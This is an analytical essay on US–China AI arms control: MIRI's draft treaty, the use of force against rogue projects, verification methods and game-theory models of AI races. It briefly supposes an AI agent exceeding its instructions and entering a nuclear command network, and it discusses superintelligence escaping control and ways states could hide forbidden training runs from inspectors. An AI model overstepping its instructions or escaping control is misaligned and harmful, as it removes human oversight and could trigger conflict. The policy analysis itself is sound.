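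The drafters do not expect governments to accept all of this at once, so they propose starting in stages. First, the United States and China would promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and each would begin tracking its own chips. In the second stage, they would open secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential information about their most important AI systems every year, and give notice of large training runs. Next they would negotiate limits and test ways of checking them, and only then bring the full agreement into force. It would last until researchers could build superintelligence safely, which might take decades. Washington announced an incident channel, a second-stage measure, in September 2026, but the two governments have not yet made the first-stage promise about cyberattacks.

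Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped, someone elsewhere would probably catch up in a couple of years. The draft therefore tries to restrain countries that don't join. Members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or the machines that make them, though those countries could still rent computing power in monitored data centres. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept inspections without joining, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

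A member could leave the treaty on 12 months' notice, but during that time it would have to give up or disable its large groups of AI chips and its equipment for making advanced chips. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had no such condition. A government that wanted to race to build superintelligence would probably refuse to comply, but the other members would then have a warning while they could still respond.

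### Article XII and the use of force

Article XII allows members to attack a forbidden AI project, whether or not the country responsible has joined the treaty. It cites the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter and adds that self-defence "may require pre-emptive actions". Most such attacks would be preventive rather than pre-emptive, and few states accept preventive attacks as self-defence. The treaty could not change this for countries that stayed out, because a treaty binds only its members and the Charter overrides other treaties.

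The draft calls these attacks "protective actions". They include sabotaging a project through its networks, seizing its chips and bombing its data centres. The attacker must have credible evidence and must first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council, except in an emergency. It must limit harm to civilians, state publicly what would end the attack, and stop once the threat is gone. It may not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government. Other members promise not to retaliate against an attack that meets these conditions, and the Council reviews it afterwards. *Article XII*, from If Anyone Builds It, has almost the same wording but also requires the Council to report to a conference of all members.

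The drafters argue that governments that understood the danger would use force against a rogue project with or without a treaty. Stating this openly would make the threat clearer to anyone thinking of cheating, and would let the treaty set conditions on attacks. As precedents, they cite the Stuxnet worm and the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Both cases show that states attack weapons programmes, but not that the law allows it. Abecassis describes the agreement as a defensive military coalition and compares it with alliances between former enemies against a common threat. The comparison fits best when the United States and China act together against a third country.

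If the United States or China suspected the other of pursuing superintelligence, Article XII would still allow a preventive attack, but under a treaty. The suspicious state would judge the evidence itself. The draft presumes that any unauthorised training run above its limit is aimed at superintelligence, so even a run smaller than DeepSeek-V3's could qualify. The promise not to retaliate would also be hard to believe. If American missiles destroyed a Chinese data centre, China would probably still see the attack as a provocation, despite the treaty's wording.

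The best reply is that states already have a motive for preventive attacks, and the treaty would give them better options. MIRI points to inspections, a procedure for settling disputes and an orderly way to leave. A member accused of cheating would have to explain itself within five days. Inspections could also prevent attacks on innocent projects. In the earlier example, intelligence agencies had a 10% chance of mistaking ordinary work for a bid, and only about 32% of alarms were correct. If inspections cut that chance to 1%, about 83% of alarms would be correct, and false alarms would fall from roughly one every ten years to one a century.

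This reply is persuasive only if the inspections take place, and the draft's voting rules make that doubtful. A challenge inspection needs the consent of every Council member, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of their own sites. Under the chemical convention, an accused state cannot block an inspection by itself. A protective action needs nobody's consent in advance, so the United States would need China's permission to inspect a suspicious Chinese data centre but not to bomb it. The attacker could probably also block a finding that its attack was unjustified. The draft would be safer if each power had a right to inspect the other on request, and could use force only after the other had refused an inspection or an inspection had found a violation.

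### What rivals can see from outside

The draft relies on chips because they are much easier to find than software. Large AI data centres need big buildings, heavy cooling equipment and their own electricity supply, all of which satellites can photograph. An H100 chip draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need about 70 megawatts before counting other equipment.

Outsiders can estimate a data centre's capacity, as the research group Epoch AI has done for one that Huawei operates at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated on 6 November 2026, puts the site's computing power at about 81,000 H100-equivalents and its computing equipment's power supply at 170 megawatts. Epoch AI combined satellite images with a model of the cooling equipment, company disclosures, and information about which chips Huawei could obtain and how efficient they are. It expects the site to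 reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

The estimate depends on knowing which chips are inside. Epoch AI's figures imply that Horinger uses about 2,100 watts per H100-equivalent, which is high because Huawei's chips are less efficient than Nvidia's. If the building secretly held more efficient chips, it could do much more computing with the same cooling.

Satellites also cannot show what the chips are doing. At the speed the draft assumes, Horinger could perform 10²⁴ operations in about three and a half hours. It could complete a forbidden training run in one afternoon and serve ordinary customers the rest of the week, and its cooling equipment would look the same throughout.

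Smaller sites take longer to break the limit but are harder to find. The table gives the drafters' estimates.

| H100-equivalents in one place | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Chance of finding the site | When authorities would have registered such sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | Very high | First day |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | High | First day |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear | Day 10 |
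| 100 | 117 days | Low | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Very low | Second year |

The last row conflicts with Article V of the draft, which gives members 120 days to find and declare every group of more than 16 chips. But the smallest sites matter least at first, because if a decisive capability took 10²⁷ operations, a hidden site with 1,000 chips would need about 32 years to train it. Better algorithms would shorten that time, so the chip limits depend on research also being limited.

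### What chip records and inspections add

Sales records can reveal sites that satellites miss. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest circuits. Inspectors could compare these companies' records with the chips each country declared. Under the draft treaty, members would update their lists every 90 days and announce each transfer of chips at least 14 days ahead. They would count broken chips as working until inspectors confirmed their destruction.

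Western records are less useful for China, which makes some of its own chips and has obtained others illegally. The drafters estimate that smugglers had brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China by 2025. The lower figure is slightly more than Horinger's capacity, and the higher one is about twelve times Horinger's capacity. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* warns that the US government cannot know how China uses computing power without better information, and recommends requiring suppliers to identify their customers.

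Smuggling probably could not close China's gap with the United States in AI chip production. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Chinese factories supplied in 2028, its chip output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. But a secret project would need only enough chips for one training run, and a way to hide them or link them across many small sites.

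At declared sites, inspectors would check what the chips were doing. They could install cameras, measure electricity use and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. They could also limit the speed of the connections between chips. With the methods of 2025, training a large model requires much faster connections than running a finished one, so this limit would allow ordinary use and prevent most large training runs.

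If the Council approved a challenge inspection, the host would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours, and officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. The host could still erase a model, but it would struggle to remove 10,000 chips and their cooling equipment unseen. This makes the draft much easier to check than a ban on software built for a hostile purpose. The draft also protects whistleblowers and has members offer them asylum, since a large secret project would employ many people who might object to it.

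Military sites would be the hardest to check. The draft allows foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive facilities and relies more on automatic monitoring there, because armed forces would not let a rival walk freely around their data centres. These sites are also where a government would be most likely to prepare a disarming strike.

### What hardware-enabled guarantees would do

Special hardware could reduce the need for inspectors. In *Part III* of a study on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe a small security processor attached to each AI chip. It could let outsiders verify what the chip had done, or block uses that broke agreed rules. A sealed enclosure would disable the device if anyone tampered with it.

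The United States and China would each suspect the other of hiding a weakness in the design. One solution is to give every device two security processors, one from each side, and lock the device if their outputs differ. Each side could then trust the device without trusting the other's processor. Another solution is for each side to build the enclosures around its rival's chips, which gives both a reason to make the enclosures hard to open.

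Inspectors would also have to watch the factories and test finished devices. Suppose they took apart one in every thousand devices. If a cheat had altered 1,000 devices, the chance of catching at least one would be about 63%. That might deter someone who needed thousands of altered devices for a training run. But a thief might need only one altered device to copy a powerful model out of the system, and the chance of catching that device would be one in a thousand.

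This hardware is still a proposal. MIRI cites an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop mechanisms that could withstand a capable state's attempts to defeat them, though weaker versions could be ready in months. Existing chips would then need new parts or replacement. Until the hardware is ready, the draft relies on on-site inspectors and requires owners to switch off any chips whose use the inspectors cannot verify.

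| Tool | What it could establish | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and electricity data | Where large data centres are and roughly how big | In use |
| Sales and factory records | Who bought which chips | The records exist, but no treaty body collects them |
| Inspectors and cameras | Which chips are at a declared site | In use at nuclear facilities |
| Slow connections between chips | That a site cannot easily train large models | Possible with the methods of 2025 |
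| Rerunning declared work | Whether the operator described the work truthfully | Under research |
| Security processors on chips | What each chip has done or is allowed to do | Under research |
| Monitoring how people use finished models | Whether a permitted model is doing forbidden work | Companies do some of it, but rivals have no method they both trust |

### What would stay hidden

In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) explain that arms control has usually depended on physical measurements that experts on both sides can check. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors used neutron detectors to tell the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Researchers cannot yet examine an AI model and prove to everyone that it is harmless.

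Inspectors would know how much computing a site had done but might not know what it was for. They could read the code and data of a declared run, but the resulting model might later help either doctors or military planners. They also could not see a better algorithm in a researcher's head or on an undeclared computer.

The last row of the table has become more important since August 2025. The drafters considered it a smaller problem then because they judged that running existing models would not greatly speed up the creation of superintelligence. By July 2026, leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. Monitored chips running an existing model could be in use for answering customers' questions or for inventing the algorithm that makes the limits obsolete. A treaty signed now would have to control how people use finished models, with some of its least developed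 tools. The drafters had warned that delay could make this kind of monitoring impossible.

### How much of the first-strike danger would remain

If members complied, the treaty would prevent the sudden jump in ability that the argument for a decisive advantage depends on. In the preventive war model, the weaker state could then wait without expecting its chances to collapse. Automated research could not turn a six-month lead into a permanent one, because nobody could legally train the next generation of models.

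The treaty would not limit how governments use the models they already have. A state could still use the OpenAI models that broke through the British test network in December 2026 against a rival's command network without breaking the limits on training. America's technological lead would stop growing but would not disappear, because China could no longer legally train a model as large as those American companies already own. Scher and colleagues list the loss of that lead among the treaty's drawbacks, but Chinese leaders might hesitate to sign because they could not catch up.

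The treaty would also leave specialised military models largely unrestricted. Many systems for recognising images or sounds take fewer than 10²² operations to train, so a state could build one to look for missile trucks without telling anyone. A larger American model for tracking submarines would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. The United States would have to show Chinese officials its training code and submarine recordings, and China could still refuse. The United States would therefore be more likely to train a smaller model or insist on a military exemption. To reduce the danger of such models being used in a first strike, the treaty would need separate rules on attacks against nuclear forces and command networks.

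### Two narrower proposals from 2026

People inside the AI companies have proposed much less. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research, but does not ask anyone to slow down yet. When the statement was published in July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies had signed it. Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the idea of being able to slow down.

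The signatories disagree about what should come next, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he thinks a plan is better than panic in a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wants companies to start designing the tools voluntarily, before the government acts.

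The letter would not by itself restrain a first strike, because it limits neither AI development nor military use. It would help governments prepare for a treaty. Secure chips would take two to five years to develop, which is too long to wait in a crisis, so the research has to start before governments agree on any limits.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and one of the signatories, called for a slowdown in September and set out principles for American legislation on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on how people build and govern it. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* describes the main measures. Companies would have to assess the risks before training advanced models or using them internally. Independent testers would examine the models, the government could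 block unsafe ones, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies with employee-like access. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successor.

The wait would slow progress most when AI was improving fastest. If a new generation of models took six months to develop, a 75-day wait would lengthen that to about eight and a half months. If automated research cut development to one month, the same wait would lengthen it to three and a half months, slowing progress to less than a third of its unrestricted speed. As in the preventive war model, a slower rise makes a preventive attack less likely. Anthropic plans to try a wait of only 14 days, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). With one-month development, that would still leave progress at about two-thirds of its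 unrestricted speed.

Amodei's plan is also meant to keep the United States ahead. It would block sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cut off Chinese access to data centres abroad, and protect American models from theft and copying. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. China already suspects that American calls for a slowdown are a coordinated attempt to stop it catching up, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026). The plan could therefore make an accident or a sudden American breakthrough less likely, but also confirm China's fear of falling permanently behind.

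Congress has not passed any of this. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) expects legislation to have a better chance when Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, though President Trump may resist. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go further and ban superintelligent AI permanently. An American ban would keep the United States from building a decisive capability, but it would not bind China.

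The waiting period would reassure both countries more if China adopted it too. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei's September plan included coordination with authoritarian governments as a last step, after democratic countries had agreed on common standards. But a company could break the rule by giving a finished model research tasks on its own computers, and no satellite could detect the violation. To check a shared waiting period, the United States and China would each have to let evaluators the other trusted work inside its leading laboratories.

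## Why some arms limits held and others failed

It would be unusual for one power to let the other's evaluators work inside its laboratories, but any limit on weapons is fairly unusual. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states. Research on these agreements helps explain which limits states accept and whether the leader in AI would accept one.

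### What makes a limit work

Lamberth and Scharre argue in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that a limit succeeds if states want it and it is practical. States are more likely to want to limit a weapon that is horrible, indiscriminate or destabilising, and less likely if it is useful in war. A limit is practical if the rule is clear, armed forces can obey it, rivals can check that they do, and only a few states have to agree.

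A weapon's usefulness tends to matter most in whether limits on it hold. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than chemical ones, but nearly every state has renounced chemical weapons while the nuclear powers have kept their arsenals. A decisive AI capability would be more useful than either, which is the best reason to expect states to refuse a limit. It would also be extremely destabilising, which is a reason to expect them to accept one. Concern about stability kept the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in force for 30 years, but the missile defences of 1972 gave little protection, so the United States and the Soviet Union gave up less than an AI leader would.

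The small number of countries involved is more encouraging. At first, only the United States and China would have to agree, much as only two superpowers had to during the Cold War. Theft and copying of AI models would increase the number of countries that have to agree.

Clear rules are harder to write for a new technology. Before the First World War, states banned poison gas only in projectiles, so the wording allowed Germany to release chlorine from canisters at Ypres in 1915. MIRI's draft treaty has a similar gap, since it limits the training of new AI models but not the military use of existing ones.

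Armed forces can also break a rule by accident. Britain and Germany began the Second World War avoiding attacks on each other's cities. In August 1940 German bombers flew off course and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in return, Hitler ordered the Blitz, and the restraint ended. An AI agent that exceeded its instructions and entered a nuclear command network could end an agreement in the same way.

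Legal force seems to make little difference to whether an agreement holds. Lamberth and Scharre think that states comply mainly because they fear others will respond in kind. They cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other. Reciprocity can therefore support a limit on building a decisive AI capability, but not a promise about how to use it afterwards, when the other side could no longer respond in kind.

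### Inspections that reveal too much

Inspections that can confirm a state is keeping to an arms limit may also reveal how to defeat that state in a war. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider this the main obstacle to arms control. In their model, a state must be open enough for its rival to detect cheating, but not so open that the rival gains too great a military advantage. Sometimes no level of openness meets both conditions, so the two sides keep arming even though both would be better off with a deal.

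Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the 1991 Gulf War because it thought the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. The inspections therefore never reassured the rest of the world, which contributed to the war of 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them to be sure that Germany stayed weaker. The great powers did limit their largest warships, which spies could monitor without inspectors. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each side could watch from outside.

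In the model, fast AI progress would make this problem worse. Suppose that a state would lose benefits worth 100 if a deal collapsed, and that a successful secret programme would be worth 500. The programme costs 2 a month and has a 5% chance of succeeding each month. To deter it, the rival needs about a 19% chance of catching it each month. If automated research raises the monthly chance of success to 20%, the rival needs about a 98% chance of catching it each month. Inspections that thorough would expose many more secrets.

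How many secrets an inspection exposes depends partly on the technology. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe studied 24 kinds of weapon technology, most of which also have civilian uses. Inspectors have to look more closely if the military and civilian versions are hard to tell apart. A close inspection exposes more unrelated secrets if armed forces and businesses use the technology for many purposes.

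| Are military uses easy to distinguish? | Is the technology in wide use? | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Long-range rockets since 1970 | Agreements with various kinds of checks |
| No | No | Nuclear technology | Agreements with intrusive inspections |
| Yes | Yes | Warships | Agreements that states check from outside |
| No | Yes | Cyber weapons | No arms control agreement |

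A technology can become easier to control. When the superpowers discussed a freeze on long-range missiles in 1964, Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. The United States wanted to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets still stood on open launch pads. The two governments could then limit missiles without inspections.

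Vaynman and Volpe call the combination in the table's bottom row a "dead zone" for arms control. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, they place AI in this zone and reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Inspectors can check a nuclear power station without learning much about a country's other forces, but to inspect an AI model they might need to see its algorithms and training data and learn how the armed forces plan to use it.

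Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept this for AI in general but not for superintelligence. A project to build superintelligence would need the very largest data centres, which rivals can see, and the economy would not yet depend on a system that had not been built. The state could also keep the project's computers separate from its military ones, so that inspectors would learn less about its armed forces. The size of the data centres is a good reason to think that rivals could find them, but rivals would still have to tell a forbidden training run from ordinary work at the same site.

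Limits on software are also hard to verify, because a state can change it after the inspectors leave. Lamberth and Scharre suggest monitoring it continuously, but warn that a routine update on the eve of a conflict could look like cheating. States could instead limit something visible from outside. Several Cold War treaties restricted whole classes of missile, not only those that carried nuclear warheads, because nobody could easily see what a missile carried. Limits on AI chips apply the same idea by restricting hardware instead of software.

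Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies to make military AI easier to recognise. Members would run military AI on separate hardware or isolated networks, or give it markers that others could verify. Companies might join to win government contracts and keep access to valuable markets. The cartel could make later limits easier to check, but a state could follow its standards and still build a system capable of a disarming strike. Vaynman and Volpe also assume that no country's lead will last long enough to exploit, so their plan is least useful if one does, which is the case that most worries treaty advocates. Clearly marked military data centres would also be easier targets for a preventive attack.

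### Few verified agreements since the 1990s

In September 2026 the Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament at Uppsala University, Sweden, published *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues. The paper analyses 128 arms control agreements from the Centre's database. The data cover 1817 to 2021, a longer period than the title suggests. The research took place at a two-day event in April, where about 60 arms control professionals, early-career researchers and graduate students worked with the Centre's data.

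The agreements differ in how much oversight they provide. At the highest level, an independent body has access and can confirm what states report. At the next, states report on themselves and nobody checks. Under weaker agreements, members can only raise concerns with each other. Nearly 40% have no oversight.

States made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s, and two in the 2010s, including New START, which has since expired. A treaty on superintelligence would need some of the most demanding inspections ever attempted, and states have agreed on hardly any new inspections in the past quarter century.

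Wan and colleagues conclude that verification requires mutual trust when both sides feel highly vulnerable, and that this opportunity has passed. But they also say that the most durable systems arose when adversaries stood to lose everything from undetected cheating and had no other way to discover it. The second explanation is more hopeful for AI, because it does not require the United States and China to trust each other first. Coe and Vaynman likewise find that good enough monitoring makes trust unnecessary. A War on the Rocks analysis of a broader range of cases adds that arms control is possible whether relations are tense or good.

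The counts are also a rough measure. They give a minor agreement the same weight as a global treaty, and they show when states made agreements, not how many still work. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, dates from 1993, and its inspectors are still active. States may have made fewer new agreements partly because they had already covered the weapons that were easiest to inspect.

Wan and colleagues recommend regulating autonomous weapons through the approach that produced the ban on cluster munitions. Willing states left the consensus-bound UN talks in 2007, set a two-year deadline and allowed decisions by vote. The convention has 111 signatories and can damage the reputation of countries that use cluster munitions. But the United States, Russia and China have not joined it or the landmine ban.

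### Whether the leader would agree

Even perfect inspections would not help if the leading state preferred to race. Researchers have used game theory to study when a leading state would prefer to race, and they reach different answers mainly because they make different assumptions about how much the winner would lose in a race.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two equal countries that each choose careful or accelerated development. The country that builds AGI first gains more than the other. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss, which represents dangers such as losing control of the AI or a war between great powers.

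Suppose winning is worth 100 and losing 20, and accelerating against a careful rival raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 80%. Before counting the shared cost of acceleration, the country gains 0.3 × 80, or 24. If that cost is below 24, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each accelerates whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. If the cost is above 24, each prefers to be careful as long as the other is, so an agreement could last. The countries would still need inspections, because each would accelerate if it expected the other to.

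In a longer version of the game, each country chooses a pace and keeps to it until AGI arrives, gaining ordinary benefits from AI in the meantime. Suppose the shared loss is 10, so a country that races against a careful rival would gain 14 overall when AGI arrives. If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, both countries will stay careful as long as careful development brings each of them about 0.7 more per year than racing. If the chance is 50%, it has to bring 14 more. Restraint is much easier to sustain while AGI seems far away.

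Katzke and Futerman think the AI race is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint even to racing alone. If advocates of racing are right in their assumptions, a state that raced would risk an attack by its rivals, loss of control over its AI system, and a seizure of power at home by the few people running the project.

In one illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each state then does better by holding back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that the other will too, so inspections can be far from perfect. But if racing alone were worth 12, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does. The argument therefore depends on a lone racer facing nearly all the dangers of a mutual race. That is plausible for loss of control,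 but less so for war, because a rival has no reason to attack a secret project it does not know about.

Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which racing would be rational. In it, the United States believes that its own superintelligence would have a 10% chance of escaping control, and that China has a 20% chance of building one if the United States does not. If American leaders consider Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, they will build it. An agreement that reduced China's chance of building one to below 10% would reverse the decision.

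*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose whether to race or pause. A state that races is more likely to win, but its system has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe for everyone. The model has four possible "worlds", depending on how far one state is ahead and how harmful a loss of control would be. In "preemption", both race; in "trust", each pauses only if it expects the other to; in "subversion", the leader pauses but the laggard races to overtake it; and in "safe harmony", both pause.

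The paper's formulas give the following results for a winner-take-all race with little technological uncertainty. The loss from a catastrophe is measured in units where a safe victory is worth 1. In the last column, the leader has an 88% chance of winning if both states make the same choice.

| Cost of a catastrophe | Equal rivals | A clear leader and a laggard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
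| 2 | Each pauses if it expects the other to | The leader pauses and the laggard races |
| 5 | Each pauses if it expects the other to | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

For equal rivals, a mutual pause becomes stable at a cost of about 1.6, and at about 8.9 each rival pauses whatever the other does. Doubling the technological uncertainty lowers these thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because sprinting is then less likely to decide who wins.

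In the model, the leader is easier to persuade than the laggard, but this result depends on how the model defines a pause. When both states pause, they develop superintelligence more safely, and one of them still wins. The leader gives up little because it remains the likely winner. A treaty that actually stopped development would prevent that victory, so the leader would have to fear a catastrophe more before it agreed. The laggard would find such a treaty more attractive than the pause in the model. The model's pause would also do little to prevent a first strike, since the winner would control a system it could use against its rival.

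In both the RAND model and the one by Roussel and colleagues, a larger advantage from winning gives a state more reason to race. Katzke and Futerman reply that a larger advantage also makes the race more dangerous. Root's work is closer to the first view. In Root's simplest model, both countries sabotage each other, and cooperation becomes possible only when the model includes catastrophic risks that build up for both. A government that is confident of controlling its AI and avoiding a war therefore has little reason to accept a limit, even if its rival is terrified.

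A country that is ahead might still sign a treaty that protected its lead. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) describes how governments use arms control to gain an advantage as well as to disarm or increase stability. It finds that the Nixon administration combined these aims in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. MIRI's draft might appeal to American leaders as a way to protect their country's lead, though China would probably want something in return.

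Some sceptics think a hostile rival will not limit anything it considers critical to its goals. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, adds that Washington tends to keep observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The second objection is more serious for AI, because a long dispute over an AI project could continue until it was too late to respond. The dispute over the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk lasted at least four years without endangering American retaliation.

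Vaynman finds that doubts about a rival can make an agreement more likely. A government that is sure its rival will cheat does not negotiate. If political change makes it less sure, it may risk an agreement with strict inspections. When the superpowers agreed to ban intermediate-range missiles in 1987, American officials were unsure what the new Soviet leaders wanted, and Soviet advisers had noted President Reagan's falling popularity and the Republican defeat in the 1986 midterm elections. The change of control in Congress in January 2027 might likewise make Chinese leaders less certain of American intentions, though it could also make them doubt that any agreement would last.

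### The treaties and proposals compared

In this table, "both" means the United States and China. Limits on development include limits on possession. The last column is about a decisive AI capability, not the weapons each treaty was written to control.

| Treaty or proposal | What it limits | Does it bind both? | How others check it | Would it act before a lead became decisive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
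| UN Charter | Use and threats of force | Yes, but each can veto enforcement | Security Council and courts | No, because states may build the capability |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Development and deployment of missile defences | No, and it ended in 2002 | Satellites and other outside monitoring | Only against AI-assisted missile defences |
| New START | Deployment of long-range nuclear forces | No, and it expired in 2026 | Inspections and satellites | No |
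| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Development of nuclear weapons by states without them | Yes, but both may keep nuclear weapons | Inspections of nuclear material | No |
| US–Russian agreements on nuclear accidents and notifications | None of the three | No, China is outside | Each side relies on the other's reports | No |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Development of biological weapons | Yes | No inspectors | Only if the capability is a biological weapon |
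| Chemical Weapons Convention | Development and use of chemical weapons | Yes | Declarations and inspections | Only if the capability is a chemical weapon |
| Environmental Modification Convention | Use of natural forces as weapons | Yes | Expert committee and Security Council | No |
| Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons | Use and transfer | Yes | No inspectors | No |
| Article 36 weapons reviews | Use, with reviews during development | No, only China | Each state reviews its own weapons | No, because reviewers ignore the balance of power |
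| Autonomous weapons talks | Probably use | Undecided until 2028 | No agreed method | Unlikely |
| UN cyber norms | Mainly use | No, they are voluntary | No inspectors | No |
| 2026 declaration on military AI | Deployment and use | No, neither endorsed it | Voluntary exchanges | No |
| Mutual Assured AI Malfunction | Development, by threat | No, it needs no agreement | Spying, and perhaps inspections | Yes, if rivals notice in time |
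| US–China statements on AI, 2024–2026 | Use without human control | Political commitments only | No agreed method | No |
| Promise not to exploit a decisive lead | Use | Only if both made it | Deposits or technical restrictions could support it | No, unless it removed the ability to attack |
| AI cartel | Deployment, through common standards | Only if both joined | Separate hardware or markers | No |
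| MIRI's draft treaty | Development and deployment | Yes, if both joined | Satellites, chip records and inspectors | Yes, except for existing and smaller military models |
| Amodei's waiting period | The pace of development | No, only American companies | Evaluators inside companies | It would slow the leader but not stop it |
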